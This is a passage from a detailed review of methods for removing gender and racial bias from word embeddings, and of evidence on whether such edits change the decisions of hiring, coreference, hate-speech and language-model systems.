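They conclude that the methods mostly hide bias rather than remove it. They are right that information about gender remains, but not all of it is stereotype. Their female words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "diets", and their male words included "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery". A classifier could separate many of these by subject, because an embedding should place clothes near clothes and sports near sports. Bolukbasi and colleagues had listed keeping such associations among their aims. Comparing words on the same subject would have been a better test of how much stereotype was left.

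The distinction may not matter much to a job applicant. Gonen and Goldberg point out that a program trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to score one cluster of words lower, and so score women lower, regardless of why those words cluster.

### What projection does guarantee

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection does more than its inventors claimed. GloVe and skip-gram approximate a table M, in which the entry M(w, x) records how strongly words w and x occur together. Here, w is unbiased with respect to a pair of words x and y if M(w, x) = M(w, y). For example, "nurse" is unbiased with respect to "she" and "he" if it is equally strongly associated with both in the text.

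Suppose that the vectors reproduce the table exactly, so that M(w, x) = w · x(c), where x(c) is the context vector of x. Under a further assumption about the geometry, each context vector is the word's own vector multiplied by a constant k. Then

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w · (x(c) − y(c)) = k w · (x − y).

Projection makes w perpendicular to x − y, so the right-hand side is zero. The altered vector is therefore the one training would have produced from a text with no bias toward x or y.

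The proof assumes that the embedding reproduces its table exactly, which no real embedding does. It also requires the engineer to keep the vectors at their original lengths and to remove every direction in the span of the differences between paired words. Hard debiasing does neither, since it starts from vectors of length 1 and removes only the main direction. The result also holds only for the listed pairs. Making "nurse" neutral between "man" and "woman" doesn't make it neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman", unless the second pair differs in the same way as the first.

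This is compatible with the results in *Lipstick on a Pig*. The proof concerns how "nurse" relates to words like "she", while Gonen and Goldberg mostly measured how "nurse" relates to words like "receptionist". A text could mention men and women equally often in connection with both jobs and still describe the jobs in similar terms.

### Swapping words in the training text

An engineer who has the training text can try to balance it directly by adding a copy of every sentence with the gendered words swapped. For example, "he is a nurse" is added for "she is a nurse". If the list of gendered word pairs is complete, every word outside it then occurs equally often near "she" and near "he". Projection only imitates this equality, while swapping produces it without any assumption about how well the vectors fit the table.

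The list again determines what the method removes. Swapping also weakens the link between "ovarian cancer" and women unless someone exempts sentences about it. English complicates swapping because "her" sometimes corresponds to "him" and sometimes to "his", and first names have no obvious partners. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, point out the more basic limitation that the method is no use to someone who has only the finished vectors. Swapping also leaves in place the other words that appear near both "nurse" and "receptionist", so a classifier might still separate typically female jobs from typically male ones.

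### Finer lists, or a dictionary

Kaneko and Bollegala's gender-preserving method (2019) uses four groups of words: 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 stereotypical occupations. They took the occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues and the gendered words from Zhao and colleagues. Two annotators picked the neutral words from the 3,000 most common words in English.

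A neural network called an autoencoder then learns to convert each vector into a new one. Training rewards it for meeting several demands at once:

- One small network must be able to recognize the feminine words from their new vectors, and another the masculine words.
- The neutral and stereotypical words must be perpendicular to the gender direction.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original vectors from the new ones.

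They tested the result on 440 questions, each with four pairs of words. One pair differs in gender by definition, such as waiter and waitress, one is stereotypical, such as doctor and nurse, and two are unrelated to gender. The program picks the pair whose difference is most nearly parallel to the difference between "he" and "she". It picked the stereotypical pair 10.9% of the time with ordinary GloVe vectors and 8.0% with the gender-preserving version. But an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the vectors reduced the rate to 8.2%, so the gender terms added very little on this test.

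With gender-neutral GloVe, the program picked the stereotype far less often, 1.4% of the time, and applying the gender-preserving method on top of it reduced this to 1.1%. Hard debiasing seemed to do reasonably well at 9.5%, but it did badly on the 40 questions whose definitional pairs were not used in training. On those, the program picked the stereotype 47.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the unaltered vectors. This is to be expected of a method that relies on word lists, though 40 questions built from two pairs of words are a small sample.

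The dictionary-based method needs no list of biases. It assumes that dictionaries define words without prejudice, and represents each WordNet definition by a vector s, the weighted average of its words' vectors. It then splits the defined word's own vector into a part along s and a part perpendicular to s. An autoencoder learns new vectors that preserve the original information as far as possible, agree with the definitions, and are perpendicular to the part the definitions don't account for. The definitions therefore determine what the method spares, although lexicographers didn't write them for this purpose.

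The table shows WEAT effect sizes before and after.

| Association | Word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects with pleasantness | 1.46 → 1.35 | 1.48 → 1.54 | 1.29 → 1.09 |
| European and African American names with pleasantness | 0.46 → 0.16 | 1.33 → 1.04 | 0.79 → 0.46 |
| Male and female names with career and family | 1.91 → 1.87 | 1.86 → 1.85 | 1.65 → 1.42 |
| Mathematics and arts with gender | 0.85 → 0.53 | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.14 → 0.86 |
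| Science and arts with gender | 1.18 → 0.96 | 1.21 → 1.44 | 1.16 → 0.88 |

The method's main attraction is that it weakened the racial association in all three embeddings without anyone specifying race. But in GloVe, it strengthened the links between gender and both mathematics and science. In two of the three embeddings, it also weakened the association of flowers with pleasantness, which nobody wants to correct.

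The assumption about dictionaries is also doubtful. Kaneko and Bollegala found that some occupations stayed close to the female side, and traced this to the dictionary definitions. WordNet defines one sense of "nurse" as "a woman who is the custodian of children", and defines "homemaker" as a wife whose husband earns the family income.

In a separate comparison on GloVe vectors, the association of science and arts with gender had an effect size of 1.22 before any alteration. It was 1.13 in gender-neutral GloVe, 1.05 after the dictionary method, 0.78 after the gender-preserving method and −0.11 after hard debiasing. Hard debiasing gets closest to zero because this test uses words like "he" and "she", and the method is designed to separate other words from these. When Gonen and Goldberg used names instead, the association remained after hard debiasing.

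### Race, religion and combinations of groups

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their formulas for sets of any size, so a set could contain two words, such as he and she, or three, such as church, mosque and synagogue. The method subtracts each set's average from the vectors of its words, then finds the directions along which the remainders vary most. Three religions generally need at least two directions, because three points rarely lie on one line. Kocadag and colleagues credit Thomas Manzini and colleagues with extending hard debiasing in this way to characteristics with more than two groups, such as race and religion.

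Equalizing is harder to justify here. It would give "church", "mosque" and "synagogue" the same vector apart from the religious directions. That would stop "terror" from lying closer to "mosque" than to the other two, but it could also loosen the link between "mosque" and "minaret". Someone also has to list the words that belong to one religion by definition, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for gender, and people could disagree about this list in many more ways.

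One way to avoid listing every group is to choose traits that stereotypes attribute to groups and remove those, rather than the differences between groups. Psychologists have proposed that stereotypes vary mainly in warmth and competence. One can calculate a direction for each from pairs of opposites, like "genuine" and "fake" or "able" and "unable", and remove it from the vectors of words for any group.

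In January 2026 Kocadag and colleagues applied this idea to combinations of race and gender in word2vec, GloVe and ConceptNet's vectors. They made vectors for more than 1,600 combinations by adding the vectors of a gender word and a race word, or by joining them end to end. They tried three ways of weakening the warmth and competence directions. Linear projection removes a vector's component along a direction, as neutralizing does. Partial projection keeps some of that component to preserve meaning, and subtraction takes the same vector away from every word's vector.

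Kocadag and colleagues measured how well the vectors kept their quality, not how much bias was left. Their main score compares the groups' rankings by closeness to words for warmth and competence before and after the change, with 1 meaning an identical order. It was above 0.997 for every method and embedding, which they take as a sign that the vectors stayed coherent. But if the groups that were closest to "friendly" or "intelligent" before are still the closest afterwards, the stereotypes may remain too, so a successful method might be expected to score lower.

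### Six characteristics at once

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested hard debiasing on widely available embeddings in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025). The researchers used GloVe, word2vec and spaCy vectors, and single-word vectors from the language models BERT, SBERT and GPT-2. They debiased each embedding first for gender, then successively for age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, and applied four measures before and after.

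The results depended on the measure. Direct bias fell to nearly zero in most cases, as it should if the method works. Most of the stereotypes that WEAT had detected weakened, although the link between age and responsibility grew stronger in SBERT and GPT-2. A simple nonlinear classifier, which uses a word's five nearest neighbors, could still predict the direction of the word's original bias. Its accuracy was 92% for gender in GloVe and above 77% for every characteristic in every embedding.

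The vectors got worse on analogies. The researchers tested each embedding on 95 questions such as "rich is to invest as poor is to what?". The number of answers they considered biased rose for all six embeddings, including from 17 to 33 for GloVe and from 16 to 41 for BERT. The total across embeddings rose from 28 to 78 for disability but fell only from 15 to 14 for gender.

The increase in stereotyped answers after debiasing is better evidence of damage to the embeddings than of new prejudice, because nonsensical answers also became more common and several embeddings began to repeat the same word. GPT-2 then gave "uncle" as the answer to every question about men and women. SpaCy's vectors gave "unemployed" for ten of the 15 questions about rich and poor, which counts as a stereotype but may be no more meaningful than "uncle".

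The choice of word pairs probably contributed. To define ethnicity, Dwyer and colleagues used pairs such as "brown" and "white", "foreign" and "English", and "south" and "north", which have little in common. Outside GPT-2, no main direction accounted for more than 40% of the variation among its pairs, compared with about 60% for gender in the original Google News study. Removing a direction that accounts for less of the variation takes away less of the bias and more unrelated information. The study also can't separate the effect of debiasing once from that of doing it six times. In addition, BERT and GPT-2 were built to represent words in context, not on their own.

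### Erasing what a classifier can detect

None of the methods described so far, including word swapping, guarantees that a classifier will fail to recover gender from the vectors. A classifier can be linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, or nonlinear, meaning that it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. Another family of methods starts with a classifier and removes from the vectors whatever information it uses to predict gender.

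Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this by repetition. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, trains a linear classifier to tell male-associated from female-associated words. If u is the direction of length 1 that the classifier relies on, the method replaces each vector x by

x′ = x − (x · u)u.

That classifier no longer works, but a new one can often use another direction. The method therefore trains a second classifier on the altered vectors, removes its direction, and repeats this until no classifier does better than guessing.

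"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender and projects out the direction the classifier uses. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The labels used in training determine what the method removes, and here they came from each word's position between "he" and "she". Applying the projection to the whole vocabulary would also weaken the difference between "king" and "queen", so an engineer who wants to keep that difference has to leave such words unaltered.

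Protecting against linear classifiers does not require thirty-five rounds of INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares INLP with a single projection along the line between the average male-associated vector and the average female-associated one. It reports that the single projection protects about as well and disturbs the words' nearest neighbors less. INLP gave better WEAT scores, though most of its effects appeared only after linear classifiers had failed.

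*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so if two groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can give them different average scores. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than ignoring the vectors, for any convex loss function, including those normally used to train such classifiers. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can exploit the difference.

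LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here E[X] is the average of all the vectors, and W is the whitening transformation, which makes the vectors vary equally in every direction. P picks out the directions in which the whitened vectors are correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a label with two values, such as male and female, the method removes at most one direction.

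The guarantee concerns the loss, not every use of a linear score. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with one group at 1, 1, 1 and −3 and the other at −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the usual training would find nothing. Yet the rule "above zero means the first group" is right for six of the eight. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank one group above the other more often than chance when their averages are equal.

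LEACE provides no guarantee against nonlinear classifiers. For example, if every word in one group is at 0, and half of the other group is at −1 and half at 1, the two groups have the same average, but a classifier that uses distance from zero separates them perfectly.

A method that works from labels can also remove too much. If nurse and receptionist are labeled female and captain male in the toy vocabulary, the averages of the two groups differ by (0.9, 1.2, 0.1). The direction to remove then consists mostly of the second number, which has nothing to do with she and he. After the single projection, all three occupations point in the same direction. This happens because the labels don't separate the gender of the people who usually do a job from the nature of the work. The same problem would arise in 300 dimensions, but the damage would be far smaller than with only three numbers per word.

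### Nonlinear classifiers and particular tasks

To deal with nonlinear classifiers, one can use one in the projection. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the protected attribute and moves each vector towards the point where the network is undecided. If p is the probability that the network gives to one of two groups, the method reduces

½ (log p − log(1 − p))²,

which is zero when p is one half. This targets the network in question, and it doesn't prove that a different one would fail. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same weakness in earlier adversarial methods, like the one that Zhang and colleagues tried on hospital notes: even when the attribute seemed protected, new classifiers of the same design could often recover it.

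To guarantee that no classifier could recover gender from the vectors, the vectors would have to be statistically independent of gender. Some recent methods aim for that, but complete independence would also rule out any useful association that differs by gender.

SPLINCE instead offers a weaker guarantee of erasure but more control over what is preserved. It makes the groups' averages equal, as LEACE does, but also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a label for the task, such as a diagnosis. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) presents both methods as special cases of one framework, in which the engineer specifies a target for the concept to erase and another for the task. Whoever supplies the task label therefore decides what to preserve. If the task and gender are correlated with the vectors in the same direction, no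 linear edit can preserve one and erase the other. SPLINCE has the same guarantee as LEACE against linear classifiers, and neither has one against nonlinear classifiers.

Knowing the task also matters for the erasure itself. Suppose that in a set of vectors representing people, female nurses are at 1 and male nurses at −1, while for surgeons the values are reversed. If all four groups are the same size, men and women both average zero, and LEACE would change nothing. But anyone who looks only at the nurses can still tell the men from the women perfectly.

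Ravfogel and colleagues recognized this problem. In their experiments on classifying people by profession, they trained the classifier in each round on members of a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise contrasts erasure over the whole data set with a constraint applied separately within each task category. Both remedies require task labels, which a developer who releases an embedding for general use doesn't have.

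## Whether altering embeddings changes what systems do

People who apply for a job or search the web see only a program's decision, which the program makes after a good deal of processing of the word vectors. Altering an embedding makes that decision fairer only if the change still has an effect after that processing.

### From vector to decision

A program that screens job applications might look up a vector for each word, average the vectors, multiply each number in the average by a weight, and add the results to get a score. The weights come from training on the employer's past decisions, not on the text used to train the embedding. The employer interviews the applicants with the highest scores.

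Let x and y be the averaged vectors of two applications, and a the list of weights. The scores then differ by

a · (x − y).

Suppose the applications are identical except that a referee wrote "she" once in the first and "he" in the second. In the toy vocabulary, these words differ by (1.6, 0, 0), so the scores differ by 1.6 times the first weight, divided by the number of words. If that weight is zero, the two applications get the same score. If the employer used to favor men, training will probably make the weight negative, and the program will give women lower scores. Hard debiasing wouldn't prevent this, because it is designed to keep the vectors for "she" and "he" different.

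The final step can strengthen an association. If 100 applications are almost equally good and only ten people get interviews, scoring men very slightly higher could result in all ten being men.

Training can also change the vectors. Some developers keep the embedding fixed, or "frozen", while they train the rest of the system. Others let training adjust it, which can weaken an association or bring back one that somebody removed. A search engine that ranks documents only by cosine similarity has no other weights to train, so any association in the vectors directly affects the ranking.

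### Amplification

Amplification means that a system shows an association more strongly than its training data do. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured it in programs that label photographs. The programs used image features rather than word embeddings, but they learned from labeled examples, as a résumé classifier does. In one program's training photographs of cooking, about 67% of the cooks were women and 33% were men, a gap of just over 33 percentage points. On new photographs, the program labeled 84% of the cooks as women and 16% as men, a gap of 68 points.

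To see how this can happen, suppose 67 of 100 cooks are women, and the program can recognize the gender of half the women and half the men. If it guesses "woman" for the rest because most cooks are women, it will label 83 or 84 of the 100 as women. The real program may not work exactly this way, but any program designed for accuracy can benefit from guessing the majority when the picture is unclear.

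To measure amplification, Zhao and colleagues took each activity that leaned towards one gender and subtracted that gender's share in the training data from its share in the output. The average increase was 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, although only 46% of them showed any amplification. Where one gender already made up more than 70% of the people, the average increase was 7.2 points. A second program, which labeled objects, had an average increase of 3.6 points and showed amplification for about two-thirds of the objects.

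They corrected the outputs without changing the trained models. Their method adjusts the labels for a whole batch of photographs to bring each activity's gender ratio, where possible, within five points of the ratio in the training data. On test data, this reduced average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 24.14% to 24.01% for activities and from 45.40% to 45.38% for objects. Because the method corrects only toward the training ratio, at best it returns the cooks to about 67% women.

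Zhao and colleagues left open whether other kinds of programs amplify associations as much, and later results vary. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that skip-gram vectors strengthened gender associations for words from stereotyped analogies but not for randomly chosen words. The image generators that drew every nurse as a woman in 2025 are a more extreme case. Some recent language models instead favor the groups that employers have tended to reject.

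### Does WEAT predict unfair behavior?

Engineers often check an altered embedding with an intrinsic measure, which uses only the vectors. WEAT is the most common one. An extrinsic measure tests a system built on the vectors, for example by comparing its error rates for women and men. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues counted 34 recent conference papers that used WEAT or its version for sentences, but they knew of no research showing that improving an intrinsic score improves an extrinsic one.

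They tested this on two tasks. One was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the farmer is the one screaming, but a program that relies on stereotypes may attach "she" to the nurse. The extrinsic measure was how much better the program did on sentences that fit a stereotype than on those that contradict one. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where they compared performance on tweets aimed at different groups, such as women and men.

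The researchers needed many embeddings with different amounts of bias, so they altered word2vec and fastText vectors to increase or reduce it. One method removed sentences from the training text, either those that fit a stereotype or those that contradict it. The other, called Attract-Repel, adjusted the vectors after training, for example by moving "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper". They then froze each embedding, trained a system on it, and recorded both kinds of score.

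The design had 32 combinations of task, embedding software, word list and performance measure. A clear positive correlation appeared only for coreference with word2vec, and it was moderate. Coreference with fastText showed none. English hate speech showed no overall relationship, because a positive correlation for one way of altering the vectors canceled a negative one for the other. In Spanish, there were no positive correlations for gender and only one for migrants, which the researchers attributed to noise.

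Differences between the unaltered embeddings were also hard to predict. With fastText, precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

The Spanish results also show that a translated test can easily measure the wrong thing. "Ciencia" (science) and "escultura" (sculpture) are both grammatically feminine, as were most nouns in the existing Spanish lists for science and art. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to lie close together, so a score from those lists would partly measure grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote new lists that balanced masculine and feminine forms.

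They concluded that engineers should measure bias in the application rather than rely on WEAT. However, their experiments didn't include hard debiasing, which they expected to change WEAT scores without changing applications, because it leaves a word's neighbors much the same.

### Matching the word lists

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the comparison often measured one bias in the embeddings and a different one in the systems that used them. One of the WEAT lists tests whether words for mathematics are closer to words for men than words for the arts are. The coreference test, WinoBias, tests whether a program more readily links "he" to doctors and "she" to secretaries. An embedding could have one of these associations without the other.

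They took their word lists from the extrinsic tests instead. For WinoBias, these were the stereotypically male and female jobs in its sentences and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words that were unusually common in hateful tweets or in tweets about a particular group, and checked them by hand. They then altered embeddings to 45 levels of bias and calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two scores put the embeddings in the same order.

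| Extrinsic measure | WEAT with matched lists | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech by gender of target, word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech by gender of target, fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

A second intrinsic measure, based on a small classifier, correlated moderately with WinoBias (0.56 to 0.67). For hate speech, however, only one of the 12 correlations with WEAT scores, 0.33, had a p-value below 0.05, even with matched word lists. Correlations with the difference in performance between tweets in white-sounding and African American-sounding English ranged from −0.23 to 0.24.

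Measurement may explain only part of the contrast for WinoBias. When Katô and Miyao measured bias with the matched lists, they also altered the vectors using expanded versions of those lists. When they measured it with the standard lists, they altered words related to careers, school subjects and family. The high correlations therefore come from embeddings in which they had moved the job words that the coreference test uses. The experiment shows that a matched score can work well, but not how much of the improvement comes from better measurement.

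Together, the two studies suggest that WEAT is informative when a system's decision closely resembles the comparison WEAT makes. A coreference program links a pronoun with a job, and WEAT compares the vectors of pronouns and jobs. The correlations were just as high for WinoBias sentences in which grammar settles the answer, so the association seems to affect decisions even when the program has better evidence. A hate speech detector judges a whole tweet, and a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. Katô and Miyao suggest this as a reason for the weak correlations but did not test it.

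WEAT can't replace testing the system, even with a correlation of 0.91. When the WEAT score was zero, the coreference program's F-score was still about 0.1 higher on sentences that fit a stereotype, so an engineer who relied on WEAT alone would have missed the program's bias.

### Comparing systems before and after debiasing

A more direct approach is to debias an embedding by a standard method and see whether the system's decisions change. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) review several such tests in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. Gender-neutral GloVe significantly reduced bias on WinoBias and did about as well as ordinary GloVe on a general coreference test. But Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could recover most words' original gender association from those vectors. Gender information can therefore remain in an embedding without having the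 same effect on every program that uses it.

The stage at which developers intervene also matters. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies on a coreference program that used ELMo, an early model with context-dependent vectors. Adding gender-swapped sentences to the program's training data worked well. The other remedy, applied only at test time, averaged each vector with its counterpart from a gender-swapped sentence and helped mainly in simpler cases. Sunipa Dev and colleagues similarly found that altering BERT's vectors only at test time didn't work when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Altering them during both training and testing was more promising. A likely reason is that weights trained on the original vectors may not suit the altered ones.

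Hossain and colleagues further trained BERT and related models on text balanced by swapping gendered words. Their bias score, which compares the probabilities of words such as "he" and "she" in sentences about professions, fell from 1.27 to 0.08 for BERT. They used other tasks to check that the models still performed well, not that their decisions had become fairer.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) examined whether reducing a model's bias still helps after someone else trains it further. The researchers trained a language model to be less biased on one or more tasks, replaced its final layer, and trained it on another task without any correction. They report that the benefit can carry over, based on four tasks that included hate speech detection and predicting occupations from short biographies. This is encouraging for a company that releases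 one corrected model for many uses, but the researchers corrected the model by training it on particular tasks, not by editing word vectors.

The clearest recent test of hard and soft debiasing gave mixed results. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, applied both methods to skip-gram, fastText and GloVe vectors, once for gender and once for race. They froze the vectors and trained a neural network to detect hateful posts. Two data sets let them examine two kinds of unfairness:

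- In 83,077 tweets labeled with the author's gender and race, they checked whether the program wrongly flagged harmless posts by women and non-white authors more often.
- In 44,671 posts labeled with the target of the offense, they checked whether the program missed more of the hate aimed at women, Black people and Asian people.

With the original vectors, only the GloVe program wrongly flagged women more often than men, and the difference was not significant, so there was little to correct. Sun and colleagues write that hard debiasing reduced wrongful flagging of women relative to men, but their figures show a decrease only for GloVe. Soft debiasing mostly made matters worse for both women and non-white authors.

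For the second problem, hard debiasing generally made the programs miss more of the hate aimed at women and minorities, and soft debiasing generally made them miss less. Nearly all of these changes could be due to chance. The exception was the skip-gram program, which missed less hate aimed at women than at men before debiasing. Both methods significantly worsened its results for women relative to men (p = 0.041 and 0.042), but this is weak evidence, because about one of the 18 comparisons should fall below 0.05 by chance.

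Sun and colleagues also found that programs with better intrinsic scores tended to miss less of the hate aimed at Black, Asian or female targets relative to the reference group, though this depended on the measure. They conclude that such scores can predict this kind of unfairness but not the wrongful flagging of authors. Their conclusion is more optimistic than Katô and Miyao's results, but it rests on only nine embeddings for gender and nine for race, and different intrinsic measures often gave conflicting results on whether debiasing had helped.

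The researchers' examples show how debiasing could help a moderator. After soft debiasing, one program raised its estimate that a post was offensive from 0.10 to 0.62. The post joked about Asian drivers by wishing readers a happy Chinese New Year and a drive to work without traffic. The researchers picked the posts whose scores had risen most, so the examples show the best cases.

### Matching résumés to job descriptions

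Many of these questions now matter most in hiring. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 firms use, must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe the case in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* as the first of its kind to target hiring algorithms so broadly.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested a simple kind of screening that depends directly on embeddings. They used three text-embedding models to turn 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations into vectors. They put different first names on the same résumés, always with the last name Williams, and ranked the résumés by cosine similarity to each job description. They then checked whether each group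 was equally represented in the top 10%.

White names did significantly better than Black names in 85.1% of the tests and significantly worse in 8.6%. Male names did better than female names in 51.9% and worse in 11.1%. Black men's names fared worst and did worse than white men's names in every test. White men's names had no overall advantage over white women's. These percentages measure how often a difference was significant, not how large it was.

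The preferences did not follow the makeup of the workforce. One model preferred female names for engineering jobs, among others, although women made up only 15.4% of the engineers in that category. Associations between occupations and gender, which much research on word embeddings has tried to remove, therefore don't explain the results well.

Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names instead, the pattern reversed: Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. The original result may therefore reflect the rarity of the Black names more than race. If so, weakening the association between Black names and unpleasant words would not necessarily help Black applicants.

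Removing names would not make résumés neutral either. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained "repaired" and "competed". *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that some language models scored those with names lower, whatever gender or race the name suggested, while others scored them higher.

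### Removing gender from a hiring program

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested whether removing gender information leads to fairer decisions. They used 24,000 synthetic applications, each with a biography, facts about qualifications, and two suitability scores, one fair and one biased by gender. They trained their programs on the biased score, since real employers rarely have a fair one, and used the fair score to see which qualified applicants the programs missed.

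They tried two remedies. One was to delete names, pronouns and titles from the biographies. The other was adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues used to try to remove gender from the vectors of hospital notes. The first remedy changes the text that goes into the embedding and the second changes what the program computes from the embedding's vectors, so neither changes the embedding itself.

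The table covers five of the nine embeddings. It shows the percentage-point difference between the share of qualified men and the share of qualified women whom the program placed in its top 100.

| Embedding | No remedy | Adversarial training | Gender words deleted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 56.8 | 33.1 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| GloVe | 62.7 | 19.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| RoBERTa | 54.5 | 21.2 | 12.9 | 25.0 |
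| OpenAI, large | 48.8 | 39.1 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| OpenAI, small | 52.7 | 35.1 | 8.9 | 25.2 |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap for all nine embeddings. With fastText, the share of qualified women the program found rose from 41% to 61%, while the share of qualified men fell from 98% to 94%. The program got better at finding qualified people overall because the gender information had mainly helped it reproduce unfair scores.

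Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that deleting gender words works better than adversarial training, and it did produce a smaller gap between men and women for eight of the nine embeddings. But the gap shrank partly because the program found fewer qualified men. With fastText, it found 84% of the qualified men and 65% of the qualified women after the deletions. Averaged over men and women, adversarial training found more of the qualified applicants for six of the nine embeddings. Combining the two remedies narrowed the gap further for five embeddings and widened it for four. Small differences mean little, because the percentages are consistent with a group of only 49 men and 51 women, so finding one more woman would raise the women's rate by about two percentage points.

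Deleting the words reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting applicants' gender from at least 97% to between 75% and 80%, depending on the embedding. A program can thus become much fairer without losing all information about gender. The remedies may work less well on real résumés, which contain more varied clues to gender than synthetic ones.

### Language models trained to avoid biased answers

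Chatbot developers usually try to change a model's answers rather than its word vectors. After the model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further on people's judgments of its responses. Bai, Wang and colleagues tested eight such models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025). On a standard test with ambiguous questions about social groups, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that it didn't have enough information.

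Bai and colleagues then used a test modeled on the IAT. They gave a model two names or group labels, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to write one of them next to each word in a list. If the list has wedding words and office words, the score is

Julia's wedding words / all Julia's words + Ben's office words / all Ben's words − 1.

The score is 1 if every word follows the stereotype and 0 if there is no pattern. In one example, GPT-4 assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and two humanities subjects and five sciences to "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed significant stereotypes on 19 of the 21 topics tested.

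The same models made biased choices in related decisions. When GPT-4 had to match a Black candidate and a white candidate to the jobs of executive and secretary, it tended to suggest the white candidate for executive. Across the eight models, decisions disadvantaged the stereotyped group significantly more often than half the time, though the effect was weaker than in the word test.

The word test also predicted GPT-4's decisions better than an embedding measure did. A one-point rise in the word test's score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the comparison favored the word test. GPT-4 did the word test and made the decision in the same conversation, so its first answer could affect its second, and the embedding came from a separate OpenAI model, not from GPT-4's own internal vectors. The result therefore does not show that a model's internal representations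 are poor predictors of its behavior.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1, also give few openly stereotyped answers but show strong implicit associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias in some cases.

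Hiring audits seem to show the opposite. Gao and colleagues asked 14 language models to assess pairs of candidates, one candidate at a time, who differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended callbacks for white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored white names, and seven favored Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points even after a correction for multiple tests. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favored men. Gao and colleagues think changes in developers' later training are responsible, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause. They also point out that favoring Black candidates because of their names is unequal treatment too.

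The way researchers pose the question may be part of the explanation. Bai and colleagues found less bias when GPT-4 judged one person at a time than when it had to assign two people to different roles. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), models also had to choose among names. GPT-3.5 favored white women's names over every other group's in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. A model can therefore pass an audit that presents applicants separately and still favor one group when an employer asks it to pick the best of several.

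## Whether to correct the embedding or the system that uses it

People who publish an embedding rarely learn what others build with it. A hospital and a recruiter may download the same file, and its association between "ovarian cancer" and women helps the hospital but can mislead the recruiter. The publisher could weaken some associations before releasing the file, or leave each developer to control what the finished system does.

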